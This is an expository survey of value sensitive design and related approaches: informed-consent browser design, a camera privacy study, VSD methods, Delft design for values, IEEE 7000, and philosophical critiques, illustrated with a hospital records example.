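In an early project that used all three investigations, Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others set out to design a web browser that would support informed consent. Websites can store small pieces of data, called cookies, in a visitor's browser and read them later, for instance to keep the visitor logged in or to track what they look at. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59% of the websites that collected identifying information neither told visitors so nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll of the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

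They started with the concept. Drawing on sources such as the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles for protecting people who take part in research, they arrived at five criteria. The first two spell out "informed" and the other three "consent":

- *Disclosure*: the person receives accurate information about the benefits and harms she can reasonably expect.
- *Comprehension*: she interprets that information correctly.
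- *Voluntariness*: nobody controls or coerces her action.
- *Competence*: she has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities that consent requires.
- *Agreement*: she has a reasonably clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw at any time.

A form can meet some of these criteria and fail others. An unconscious patient is not competent to consent, however well written the hospital's leaflet is. Another patient may understand the leaflet perfectly but not agree voluntarily, because she believes the doctor will send her home unless she signs.

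In *Cookies and web browser design*, Millett, Friedman and Felten applied the criteria to the two leading browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, tracing their design over five years from 1995. The browsers had improved by showing users more of what cookies were doing and giving them more options for refusing them. But six problems remained, and Friedman and colleagues describe several that persisted in 1999. Neither browser explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users could refuse cookies from third parties, meaning companies other than the site they were visiting, only one at a time. Both browsers could notify users when a site tried to store a cookie, but not when it tried to use one, or why. And a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user, as in 1995.

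The criteria affected this verdict. A reviewer who only counted settings would have recorded steady progress, even though a novice who never opened the settings menu was no better informed than before.

The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third parties and green for the rest. Users could ignore the sidebar or click an entry to open a tool for learning about that cookie and managing it. They called the sidebar's function *peripheral awareness* and the tool's functions *just-in-time* information and management.

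While testing these features with users during development, the team realised that a browser could satisfy all five criteria and still defeat consent by asking too often. People who are constantly asked about trivial risks grow numb and ignore serious ones, or find the questions intolerable and click the same answer every time. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, *minimal distraction*. In *Value Sensitive Design*, an earlier draft of the chapter, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003) had used a prompt for every cookie as their example of a design that serves an ethical value at the expense of usability. Their example of the two going together was a computerised election, which is fair only if every citizen of voting age can use the machine.

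Minimal distraction is a sensible addition, but it conflicts with comprehension, because understanding what a cookie does takes attention. The sidebar lets users decide when to look, so it helps only those who do, and a red entry means little to someone who has never heard of third parties. Friedman and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept. Their tests guided the design but did not establish how many people would make informed choices with it at home.

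Mozilla, the organisation behind the browser, later wrote *Reexamining Consent*, a position paper for a workshop on web standards. It argues that consent is often a poor way to control websites' access to powerful browser capabilities, partly because the consequences of a choice can be complex. A better-designed question will not help much if people cannot work out what they are agreeing to. The hospital has the same problem if it asks patients to approve every employee who might need their records. It would do better to keep billing staff out of the psychiatric notes altogether and ask patients only about choices they can understand, such as whether a relative may see their results.

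### The camera over the plaza

In the Room with a View project, a high-definition camera on the roof of a university building filmed the plaza below. In an office about fifteen feet beneath the camera, a 50-inch screen covered the real window and showed almost the same view. In preliminary results that Friedman and colleagues reported in 2006, people in the office looked at the screen as often as at a real window, but when they looked for thirty seconds or more, the real window did more to help them recover from mild stress.

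*The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) gives the full results for the passers-by, who got no benefit. Of the 750 who answered the survey, 384 were men and 364 were women (two did not give their gender). Respondents read in the questionnaire that an office nearby was showing the scene live and that faces and gestures were recognisable. They first said how they felt about this, before any mention of privacy. They then said whether the display violated their privacy, and whether it would be "all right" or "not all right" to show the picture in seven settings, from an office in the building to millions of homes across the world.

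Only 22% of people said that the office display violated their privacy (27% of the women and 17% of the men), but 55% objected to at least one of the seven settings, including 16% who objected to all seven. Kahn quoted the 55% figure in the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006). Of the 165 people who saw a violation, 36% thought there would still be one even if a big sign announced the camera.

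For 61% of those surveyed, it made no difference where the picture went or how many people saw it, though the researchers had expected both to matter a great deal. Among the rest, a larger audience could be more acceptable, with 80% objecting to the picture being shown in a single flat half a mile away and 66% to its being shown in thousands of homes in the city. The interviews suggested one reason, that a crowd of viewers might help somebody in trouble. One interviewee also found the lone viewer suspicious because he had presumably gone out of his way to watch.

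To compare the watchers with the watched, the team interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each with 15 men and 15 women. The first group consisted of people in the plaza. The second sat in the office with the working screen. The third sat in the same office with the real window uncovered, and the fourth with a curtain drawn over it, and both had to imagine the screen. These are the percentages in the first two groups who said "not all right":

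| Where the live picture appears | Men watching | Men in the plaza | Women watching | Women in the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with a window, same building | 0 | 27 | 27 | 33 |
| One flat half a mile away | 0 | 21 | 53 | 47 |
| One flat in Tokyo | 0 | 27 | 53 | 50 |
| Thousands of local homes | 7 | 27 | 47 | 50 |
| Millions of homes worldwide | 0 | 40 | 47 | 50 |

Only the men's answers depended on their position. Friedman and colleagues suggest this is because women feel more vulnerable, for instance to stalking, and keep that concern in whatever role they occupy. This is an interpretation, which the study did not measure. Each column represents only about 15 people, so a single answer changes a percentage by roughly seven points. In addition, 90% of those interviewed were between 18 and 25. The gap between men's and women's views is better supported, because it also appears in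 the large survey and the university reported a similar pattern in a follow-up in Stockholm.

Men who only imagined watching the screen objected about as often as men in the plaza, while men who actually had the screen in front of them rarely objected. This matters for method because a hospital that asked doctors in advance about unrestricted access to records might hear more objections than the same doctors would raise once they had it.

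Researchers also sorted people's reasons into ten categories. Objections most often concerned informed consent (38% of answers), usually because nobody had told the people in the plaza about the camera. Privacy itself came up in 29%. Friedman and colleagues concede that asking about privacy may have led people to think of it, so the results could overstate their concern. This doubt applies less to the differences between groups, since everyone heard nearly the same questions.

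### The fourteen methods

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues collected fourteen methods that researchers had invented for VSD or substantially adapted to it. The 2019 book raises the number to seventeen. The fourteen fall roughly into three groups:

| Purpose | Method | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Find stakeholders and sources of values | Stakeholder analysis | Lists the people a system affects, and how |
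| | Value source analysis | Separates the values of the project, the designers and other stakeholders |
| Elicit values | Value scenarios | Writes stories about a technology's wider and later effects |
| | Value sketches | Asks people to draw how they picture a technology |
| | Value-oriented interviews | Asks for judgements and the reasons behind them |
| | Scalable information dimensions | Varies one factor at a time, such as distance or level of detail |
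| | Mock-ups, prototypes and field trials | Lets people react to something they can see or use |
| | Action-reflection model | Interrupts a design session with prompts about values |
| | Envisioning Cards | Draws cards that each set a short exercise |
| Analyse values and tensions | Coding manual | Sorts people's reasons into defined categories |
| | Ethnographic inquiry | Follows a community's use of technology over a long period |
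| | Model for informed consent online | Checks a system against the criteria for consent |
| | Co-evolution of technology and social structure | Designs policies, laws or licences along with the software |
| | Value dams and flows | Drops features that some stakeholders strongly oppose, then favours widely wanted ones |

The boundaries between these methods are loose. Designers can use the cards to criticise a finished product as well as to elicit values, and a scenario can serve a conceptual or an empirical investigation. The methods also work better in combination, because each misses some things. For example, when researchers asked people to sketch a "secure connection" on the web, one person drew information encrypted in transit and another drew a protected box around a place. An interviewer who only asked whether security was important would probably have had the same answer from both.

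### Stakeholder analysis in practice

One person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder, so an analyst lists *roles* rather than individuals. Friedman and Hendry name several that are easy to miss. A *bystander* is near someone using the technology. A *human data point* is a person whose details are stored in a system she cannot access, as is the case for many patients. Someone in a *nontargeted* role uses the system in a way its designers did not plan for, such as a billing clerk who looks up her neighbour.

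The analyst should then consider people outside the mainstream, such as children, members of religious minorities and victims of domestic violence. An address on a receptionist's screen is harmless to most patients, but it could be the most dangerous item in the record for a woman whose violent former husband works as a porter at the hospital.

For each role, the team writes down the likely benefits and harms and asks which values they involve. The answer can be obvious, as with an invasion of privacy, but a single benefit can also involve several values. Companionship from a robot, for example, raises questions of psychological welfare, accountability and identity. The team then writes a working definition of a few sentences for each important value. Friedman and colleagues advise against a book-length treatment because it would be hard to use in design.

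They also list and define thirteen values that computer systems often affect, from human welfare and privacy to courtesy and calmness. Critics worry that such a list favours the people whose values are on it. Friedman and Hendry accept that danger, but they point out that without a list every team would have to start from nothing, and that a list can help teams get time and money to work on values in organisations that are not used to considering them. A team can reduce the risk by drawing up its own list with stakeholders before consulting the published one.

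Finally, the team checks its analysis through interviews and observation, which may reveal groups it overlooked or show that an expected harm troubles hardly anyone. Junior employees need a way to take part with as little risk as possible, because a ward clerk, for example, is unlikely to criticise the records system in a meeting chaired by the director who bought it.

### Scenarios, interviews and cards

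A *value scenario* extends the short stories designers have long written about a person using a product. It also covers indirect stakeholders, what happens when nearly everyone has the technology, and its effects over years. Czeskis and colleagues wrote about twenty of them before they studied phones that let parents monitor teenagers. In one, which Friedman and colleagues reprint in full, a widower named Paul trusts his fourteen-year-old son. A colleague tells him that any parent who does not use a tracking app is negligent, and he secretly installs one. He learns that his son has been telling the truth, but he also learns a good deal about his son's best friend, whose parents don't know this. Then the son catches him looking, and their relationship never quite recovers. A conventional story about use would have ended with the father reassured, while this one includes the friend and shows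 how an optional app could change what people expect of a good parent.

A scenario for the hospital might take place five years after launch, when every clinic in the region shares the records. A nurse applies for a job at one of those clinics and realizes that her future manager could read about her treatment for depression, so she stops seeing her doctor. A team writing a similar scenario needs a named person, a believable pressure on that person, a technology that works as planned, and somebody who suffers from it anyway.

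Stakeholders can write scenarios too. Jill Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, among others, to write stories about how a mobile phone could keep someone like them safe. One young woman wrote that a hitchhiker with a phone at her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo", which would be true even if the phone did not work. A young man objected that calling the police about a crime could get you beaten up later. Designers who equated safety with reaching the police quickly would have missed both points. Daisy Yoo and colleagues later turned eleven of these stories into prompts. Participants built a rough model of a phone, picked a story, and wrote down what they would change in the model or why it needed no change.

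*Value-oriented interviews* mainly ask whether something is all right and why. It helps to ask why more than once. In one example, an elderly person does not mind her family knowing that she has visitors but objects to a camera that shows who they are. When the interviewer asks why again, she says that she might have a new friend and that this is none of their business. Her first answer shows a tension between her family's concern and her control over information, and her second explains what privacy means to her.

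Friedman and colleagues recommend asking about concrete or hypothetical situations, because many people cannot say much about "privacy" in general. An interviewer can describe two opposing opinions and ask which is closer to the person's own, or change one detail of a situation at a time. A hospital might ask patients whether a pharmacist may see their current medication, then their past medication, then their diagnoses, and note where the answer changes. It also helps to give people something to try, since men in the plaza study answered differently when they actually had the screen. Tamara Denning and colleagues, for example, showed heart patients rough models of ways to secure an implanted device, including a wristband and a tattooed password visible only under ultraviolet light.

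*Envisioning Cards* suit teams with less time. The set has 32 cards under four headings: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. One side of each card has a title and a picture, and the other explains the theme and sets an activity. A team can draw a card at the start of a project to get ideas, or halfway through to test a design. Suppose the hospital's designers draw "Reappropriation", one of the cards about time. They might ask who could use the access log for something other than catching snoopers, and realise that managers could use it to measure how fast each nurse works. The designers would then revise the log or record why they left it alone. The cards can't show how much this use would bother the nurses, so the designers would have to ask them.

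### Progress, not perfection

The motto "progress, not perfection" lets designers start without identifying every stakeholder or foreseeing every use, which no team can do. Friedman and colleagues don't want that limit to become a reason for ignoring values. They also want people to judge systems by human values, as they already do by reliability, efficiency and correctness, and to be able to call a system poor and its designers negligent on those grounds. Nobody expects faultless software, but a company that never tested its product has no excuse. By the same standard, a hospital could defend a records system that still allowed some snooping, but not one whose designers had never considered snooping.

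Following the motto also means leaving room for correction. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to build flexible systems, because new values and tensions often emerge after release. They also recommend providing a way to switch off any function that gives out information, and say the people concerned should be able to feel confident that it is off.

What counts as progress is less clear when a change improves one value and harms another. If the duty-roster check halves the snooping but delays an emergency doctor by twenty seconds, the motto is not enough to determine whether the hospital has moved forward. Critics attribute this kind of gap to VSD's lack of an ethical theory. Friedman and Hendry suggest studying what stakeholders care about and reasoning about the benefits and harms, using a moral framework of the team's choice if necessary. In their view, the decision is ultimately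 the designer's responsibility.

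## Design for values and how it differs from value sensitive design

"Design for values" has two senses. The broad sense covers every approach that aims to build moral values into technology from the start, including VSD. The narrow sense refers to the research programme of Jeroen van den Hoven, Ibo van de Poel and their colleagues at Delft University of Technology. A hospital that hires a specialist in design for values might therefore get someone who knows Friedman's interviews and scenarios, or a philosopher who starts by asking what confidentiality requires.

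### The umbrella term

Van de Poel uses the term in the wide sense, for approaches that share three features. They focus on values of moral importance, address them proactively, and do so systematically throughout the design process. Each feature excludes some hospital work that might otherwise qualify. A usability team that removes clicks from the medication screen works early and methodically, but mostly for convenience. An ethics committee that inspects the finished software deals with moral values, but too late to be proactive. An afternoon workshop on confidentiality before programming starts is proactive, but it is not systematic if nobody follows it up.

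Design for values also has something in common with technology assessment, in which experts traditionally advised governments on the social effects of technologies. Van de Poel now counts design for values among the newer forms of technology assessment, which try to steer a technology's development as well as judge it. Its attention to particular products and to moral values sets it apart.

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues cite van den Hoven for at least four claims that VSD and its relatives share:

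- Technology can express and embed values.
- Technologies have real and sometimes non-obvious effects on the people they touch directly or indirectly.
- It is morally significant to think explicitly about the values that a design imparts.
- Designers should bring up questions of value early.

Joseph Pitt denies that artefacts embody values, so he would reject the first claim but could accept the other three. None of the four claims specifies whose values a design should serve or what to do when values conflict, so two hospitals could accept them all and build very different systems.

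### The Delft programme

The approach van den Hoven sketches in *Values, Design and Information Technology* is called value sensitive design, although he works at Delft and not with Friedman. He subtitled the piece "The front loading of ethics" because he wants moral values to be part of research and development rather than an afterthought.

In 2015 he edited a large handbook of the field with Pieter Vermaas and van de Poel. The contents, listed by the Delft Design for Values Institute, show that the editors put chapters on VSD, participatory design and technology assessment in a part headed "Sources", treating these approaches as the programme's ancestors. Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who were among the first doctoral students of VSD's founders, wrote the VSD chapter, in which they argue for a condensed version of VSD. Other chapters cover how to design for a particular value or pair of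 values, such as accountability and transparency, democracy and justice, or inclusiveness.

Engineers have probably always paid some attention to values, but van de Poel (2015) writes in *Design for values in engineering* that they tend to do so implicitly and unsystematically. He names four challenges: discovering the relevant values, translating them into engineering characteristics, choosing between designs that serve different values to different degrees, and verifying that the result embodies the intended values. He also explores how to fit values into *quality function deployment*, an existing method for turning customers' wishes into measurable product characteristics. A hospital's supplier that already uses this method for response times could add confidentiality.

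TU Delft's course page *5.4.1 The Design for Values approach* gives three reasons for designing for values. People may reject a technology whose values clash with theirs, designers put values into their products whether or not they intend to and do it better consciously, and a design can generate or stimulate values in its users. As an example of the third, patients who can see who has opened their records may come to care more about confidentiality. But a hospital could also use design to make them care less, so it would have to justify whichever change it tried to bring about.

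### Principle and emphasis

| | VSD | Delft programme |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Human-computer interaction | Philosophy of technology |
| Technologies | Information technology first, others later | Engineering and architecture as well as software |
| Notion of value | What people consider important, with a focus on ethics | What people have reason to value |
| Moral philosophy | A framework of the team's choice, if it needs one | Moral scrutiny of stakeholders' values as a regular step |
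| Main tools | Stakeholder analysis, scenarios, interviews | Values hierarchy (from values to norms to requirements), strategies for value conflicts |

The differences in origin, technologies and tools are matters of emphasis, and the two groups borrow from each other. Van de Poel lists all seventeen VSD methods as available to designers and adds others, including text mining to trace how values change and Q-methodology to identify stakeholders' main perspectives on an issue. Friedman and colleagues cite his paper proposing the values hierarchy and treat it as a development *within* the VSD literature. Each group thus counts the other's work as part of its own field. The 2017 survey also lists the Delft approach, under the name "Values for Design", as related to VSD rather than as the category that includes it.

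The two approaches also agree on whether technology carries values. In its teaching material, TU Delft defends an "interactionist position" that is very close to VSD's interactional stance.

The two approaches differ in principle on how they define value, and the definition determines what a team may do with its interviews. Van de Poel treats the values that stakeholders express as candidates. A collective moral deliberation may reject some and add others that nobody mentioned, and he does not leave the decision to the designers or their clients alone. VSD's definition does not require this deliberation.

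Design for values and VSD differ less on moral philosophy than they appear to. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticised design for values for lacking a normative basis, while Alan Borning and Michael Muller made nearly the opposite criticism, that it relies too much on universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers work amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, so committing the approach to one theory would be undesirable. Like VSD, the Delft approach therefore prescribes no moral theory, but it requires moral argument at a point where VSD only allows it.

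Writers use these names loosely, so a project's label is weak evidence of which of these views its team holds. Van den Hoven, for example, still used "value sensitive design" in the title of a 2013 chapter on responsible innovation. How a team responded when stakeholders wanted something objectionable is better evidence of its view.

### Other approaches under the umbrella

Helen Nissenbaum's work on how computer systems embody values is known as *values in design*. *Values at Play* addresses similar questions about computer games, and Winkler's *Value Sensitive Design and Agile Development* lists it among the approaches that VSD inspired.

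Privacy by design, like safe-by-design, concentrates on one value. This makes it easier to explain to a programmer, but van de Poel warns that ignoring other values would usually be irresponsible. A team that thought only of privacy might hide a patient's allergies from the emergency doctor. Van de Poel also dislikes the word "by", because no design will ever resolve all privacy issues, and suggests "design *for* privacy" instead.

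*Participatory design* differs from all of these because it is defined by who does the designing. Future users work as co-designers instead of only answering a researcher's questions. In the handbook, Maja van der Velden and Christina Mörtberg describe the Scandinavian tradition, whose principles include equalising power relations and mutual learning. In their view, values emerge and enter the prototype during the design process, so a team need not start with a list of values. They think this makes the product more likely to represent its future users' values.

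That is plausible for users, but patients are mostly indirect stakeholders of a hospital's records system. Nurses and clerks who designed the screens together might make them fair to every nurse and clerk, yet still let staff easily open a neighbour's psychiatric history. The hospital would have to invite patients as well. VSD and Delft researchers do use participatory techniques, and a team can combine the approaches, but sharing the design work does not by itself ensure that the result protects people who took no part in it.

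### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Value-based engineering comes from Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) calls VSD the main predecessor of this approach and claims to extend it by using ethical theories to elicit values, spelling out how values become system requirements, and calling on companies to rebuild their whole innovation process around values. VSD has produced more than 200 case studies, but it has never given companies a strict process they could follow consistently, according to *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022).

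The method became a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. IEEE (2021) approved the project in June 2016 and published IEEE 7000-2021 in September 2021, with a free PDF. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group. In November 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text by a fast-track procedure as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) divides the work into five processes, which for the hospital would look roughly like this:

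1. *Concept of operations and context exploration.* The team describes the planned records system, the people it affects, the flows of data and the outside companies involved, such as a cloud provider.
2. *Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation.* Stakeholders say which values are at stake, and the hospital's leaders rank them with the stakeholders' representatives.
3. *Ethical requirements definition.* The team turns each value into requirements for the organisation or the software.
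4. *Ethical risk-based design.* The team asks what could prevent each requirement from being met and designs a safeguard.
5. *Transparency management.* The team documents its choices so that others can follow them.

A new specialist, the *value lead*, guides the team through the work without becoming the person in charge of ethics.

To elicit values, the team asks stakeholders three questions, each from a moral theory. The utilitarian question is what good and bad consequences would follow if very many people used the system. The question from virtue ethics is how the system would affect people's character in the long run. The question from duty ethics is which of the affected values people consider so important that they want society to preserve them. If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a question based on it.

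Spiekermann and Winkler tried the three questions on a start-up whose service let patients consult a doctor by video, and the doctor could then refer them to a highly rated specialist. The start-up's business plan mentioned 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible positive effects on values and 214 negative ones. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the virtue ethics question produced the most original ones, for instance that doctors who rate one another might become competitive and dishonest. The comparison with the business plan somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since business plans aren't meant to list a product's harms. But the concern about dishonest ratings was important because the company depended on ratings.

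The value lead then groups the answers. A *core value*, such as privacy, matters for its own sake in the setting. *Value qualities* are the ways a core value is expressed or undermined, such as anonymity or control over one's data. Only *value dispositions*, the characteristics that designers build in, such as encryption, are part of the system itself. For the start-up, the sorting took several days and left 14 core values. The team completes each group by drawing on law and philosophy, because stakeholders rarely think of everything that European data protection law, for example, includes under privacy.

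Spiekermann and Winkler argue that teams should not begin with a ready-made list of values, because it narrows what they notice. They describe students who analysed an app that tracked older customers inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy as the main issue. Another group had no list but visited the shop, and learned that customers most valued help from the staff and cared less about privacy if they got that help. However, only the second group visited the shop, so the visit could explain the difference as well as the missing list could.

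Leaders and stakeholders' representatives rank the core values by checking each one against the organisation's mission and stated principles, their own sense of duty, laws, and human rights agreements. They should not treat people merely as a means, and each executive has to endorse the ranking openly. In the shop's case, the legal check would move privacy up, perhaps above helpfulness. If no acceptable ranking supports the project, the organisation has to consider abandoning it.

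Spiekermann and Winkler draw on the German philosopher Max Scheler's *material value ethics*, which holds that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, that people recognise them through feeling, and that some rank above others by nature. The signs of a higher value are that it lasts longer, goes deeper and needs no further purpose. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore put respect above efficiency, and they contrast such a hierarchy with VSD's picture of values in a delicate balance. Their position goes further than van de Poel's appeal to reasons, which implies no fixed order.

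The hierarchy gives less guidance than it seems to, because a value's rank depends on how one describes it. The emergency doctor's wish for a fast screen ranks below the patient's privacy if it counts as efficiency, but probably above it if it counts as saving a life. The criteria that Spiekermann and Winkler quote from the standard do not mention Scheler's order, so a hospital can apply them without accepting it.

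Winkler concludes that letting stakeholders rate values is not an appropriate way to rank them. He had 264 people, mostly recruited through a university mailing list, rate 48 values for a navigation app from 1 to 7. Reliability, usability, dependability, simplicity and efficiency averaged above 6, while health, human well-being, dignity and justice averaged below 4. Many respondents could not see what well-being had to do with navigation. Winkler also concedes that his own method involves too many people and steps to count as lightweight.

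Even when the full procedure is followed, the person in charge still decides a great deal. Spiekermann and Winkler advised the start-up to put doctors' shared knowledge first and become a platform on which doctors helped each other with difficult cases. Its chief executive put equality first instead, which meant a lean help desk that quickly referred any patient, insured or not, and stored little data. Both rankings were defensible, but they required different software.

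After the ranking, the team writes *ethical value requirements*, preferably with testable thresholds, and enters them in a numbered *value register*. Some requirements need no software. For example, a shop whose app summons staff has to employ enough staff. For the other requirements, the team lists threats and chooses a control for each threat. Where health, safety or a legally protected value is at stake, the team also assesses the possible damage and documents the remaining risk.

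Most of the evidence that this method works comes from its developers. Spiekermann and Winkler report that three case studies found ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told them that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and that he would use it again. They also report a failure at a telemedicine company that had already fixed its business purpose, where managers were reluctant to change it.

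The standard is voluntary, and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) argues that frameworks without legal force may do little about large-scale risks compared with binding rules such as the EU's AI Act. Organisations don't have to report using the standard, so the known cases are an incomplete record. The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply the method to its online portal for residents, and a European Defence Agency white paper recommends it for AI in defence. Austrian Standards offers a certificate, *Value-based engineering ambassador*, to individuals who master the method. Researchers have applied the method to smart toys, food delivery apps and, in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), a career-counselling chatbot.

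Complying with the standard doesn't guarantee a fair or private product. The Standards Council of Canada's *ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022* notes that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms that apply values such as fairness and privacy.

### One records system, three results

Suppose the hospital's nurses are also its patients, and some travel to another town for treatment because colleagues could read their records at home.

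A VSD team would be most likely to discover this, since it looks for people with two roles and asks them why they act as they do. It would produce an account of who avoids the hospital and why, a working definition of privacy that covers colleagues, and a prototype that hides staff members' records from the general search. The team might also design a personnel rule so that a nurse who found a gap could report it safely. If managers objected that they needed the records to check sick leave, the team would note a tension and look for a way to ease it.

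Delft researchers would ask whether the managers' wish deserves a place in the design. They could accept that a ward needs to know who is fit to work but deny that this gives anyone a reason to read a diagnosis. They would also question the existing requirement that every department can open every record, by asking why the hospital wants it. If the reason is emergency care, that does not justify giving the billing department the same access. The hospital would get a set of requirements with the moral reasons for each, and a test of whether the system protects nurses when staff use it as intended.

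Under IEEE 7000, the director would have to endorse a ranking of values, and the register would contain entries such as these:

| Number | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | Privacy |
| 1.1 | Value quality | Staff can be patients without their colleagues finding out why |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | Only the treating team opens a staff member's record, and a privacy officer reviews every exception within one working day |
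| 1.1.1.1 | Threat | A colleague uses a login that the ward shares |
| 1.1.1.1.1 | Control | Each employee logs in by tapping a personal card |

The requirement about the privacy officer is organisational, so no programmer can meet it. If the hospital later left the post empty to save money, anyone with access to the register could see which promise it had broken and which executive had endorsed it.

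## Which stakeholder values designers should accept

Suppose the hospital's design team interviews patients and staff, and most of them want the records system to flag anyone with a history of addiction, so that everyone on the ward can see it. The patients say they would feel safer, and several nurses say that addicts lie about their pain. The team now knows what these people value, but it still has to decide whether to build the flag.

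Cases like this are behind a persistent philosophical criticism of VSD, which runs as follows:

1. Interviews and surveys show what people care about.
2. Some of what people care about is wrong.
3. VSD aims to serve moral values.
4. VSD therefore needs a further standard for deciding which of people's values to accept.

In a much-cited 2011 article, Noëmi Manders-Huits argues that value sensitive design (VSD) offers no way to distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims". The article is also a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology* (Huits, 2010). *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* repeated the criticism in March 2026.

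### How strong the argument is

Interviews are a less reliable guide to what people care about than the argument assumes. Huits imagines an online system that advises patients with aneurysms (dangerous bulges in a blood vessel) on their care. The patients fill in a questionnaire, but they don't know how the system reaches its advice or what the alternatives are. If many patients said they feared for their autonomy, the designers would not know what the patients meant by the word, and some patients might have misunderstood the system. She makes the same criticism of a survey of web users by Friedman, Nissenbaum and others, in which 67% mentioned security and 49% privacy as a risk, although the researchers had not clearly defined either term. People may also change their minds once they have experienced a technology.

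Solving these problems requires better interviews as much as a moral standard. VSD interviewers already ask people why they hold a view. In the hospital, this would reveal the nurses' belief that addicts lie, which the team can check. Asking for reasons therefore provides some of the information needed to judge a value, but someone still has to make the judgment.

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that people can care about the wrong things, and VSD's own list of values includes freedom from bias. Umbrello (2018) argues in *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* that moral intuitions are not enough for judging new technologies, although designers can still learn from them. Recognising which values are wrong is harder. The addiction flag, for example, is not a clear case of prejudice, because a few patients do threaten others and wanting to be safe in a hospital bed is reasonable.

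Whether VSD has to serve moral values depends on what a team uses it for. *Being Concerned with Substances of Concern*, a 2026 article on ethical dilemmas in circular product design, uses VSD to prompt reflection rather than to produce technical changes. A researcher who only wants to record what people care about doesn't need grounds for rejecting any of it, but a team that goes on to build something needs such grounds.

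The argument therefore shows that each design project needs a moral standard, but not that VSD itself must contain one. A court needs laws, but a technique for questioning witnesses need not include them. Nor does the argument show that the standard must be an ethical theory, since a team might rely on human rights law or a professional code. Huits's claim that VSD should be complemented with an explicit ethical theory goes further than the argument supports.

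Her own example also shows that a VSD project can have a standard without a theory. She criticises UrbanSim for letting stakeholders select whichever indicators matched their values, but the team allowed this because the project was committed to fairness, accountability and democracy. The team was not simply giving in to people's whims, though one can still ask what justified those commitments.

### From "is" to "ought"

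Huits also argues that VSD risks the *naturalistic fallacy*, by which she means inferring what designers ought to do from what people happen to value. Friedman and colleagues reject this inference, but Huits objects that they tie values to people's interests and desires, which she considers a sociological conception of values rather than an ethical one.

A survey result alone never implies a design decision. The inference becomes valid if the team adds a moral premise, such as "designers ought to give people what they want unless it harms others", but then the team is no longer deriving "ought" from "is" alone. Huits's charge is therefore most convincing as a complaint that VSD teams leave their moral premises unstated. In the hospital, stating the premise would raise the question of whether the flag harms the people it marks.

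Her remedy, which she calls *value-conscious design*, would make such premises explicit. The design team states its moral aims and the theory behind them, and specifies whose values it will consider and how it will study them. It also includes a *values advocate*, who gives reasons for including some stakeholders and not others, points out conflicts between values, and questions design choices.

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree that VSD teams need an ethical theory. A single general principle, such as "maximise overall happiness", is usually too abstract to settle a particular case. People who reason from case to case still need some principle to decide which similarities between cases matter. Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore recommend *mid-level* theories, such as the principles Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medical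 ethics, which include respect for autonomy. A mid-level principle creates an obligation that holds unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger one, and people make the principle more specific for each field.

Jacobs and Huldtgren's main reason is that people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree at this level. For example, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant may both want researchers to respect people's autonomy. This helps a design team whose members come from different disciplines. It helps less with the flag, since the team can agree on autonomy and safety and still disagree about what to build. Jacobs and Huldtgren concede that people rank and balance such principles differently. They also leave the choice of theory to each team, and *Ethics and Values in Design*, a 2021 review, notes that they do not advance a particular one. A team could then choose whichever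 theory supports what it already wanted to do, although it would at least have to defend the choice in public.

### Substantive and procedural standards

Researchers have since proposed more definite standards. A *substantive* standard specifies in advance what matters morally, while a *procedural* standard specifies how people should decide and relies on that procedure to justify the result.

Aimee van Wynsberghe's standard for healthcare robots is substantive and comes from care ethics, which judges actions by how well people look after one another. She groups the values of care under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Designers have to interpret these for the setting (a hospital or a nursing home), the task (such as lifting or feeding), the people involved and the type of robot. A team applying the standard to the flag would focus on the nurse at the bedside,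 who cannot respond well to a patient's pain if she has learned from the screen to doubt it. The standard is less useful for judging how the flag affects a researcher or an insurer, who uses the same record but does not care for patients.

*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) bases its standard for judging designs on the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. A *capability* is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not a person takes it up. Nussbaum lists ten that everyone is entitled to, including good health, emotional attachments, respectful relations with others, play, and control over one's surroundings. Jacobs asks whether a design brings all its intended users up to a minimum level of the relevant capabilities. If it leaves a group below that level, the design may be unjust as well as inadequate.

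Her example is a town hall with two steps and a raised doorsill. People in wheelchairs cannot get in, so they cannot take part in the political decisions made there. The building is the same resource for everyone, but people differ in how well they can turn it into an opportunity. Capability theorists call the causes of such differences *conversion factors*. These can be personal, like a disability, or social or environmental. For example, a fitness tracker does little for the health of a woman whose neighbourhood is too dangerous to run in.

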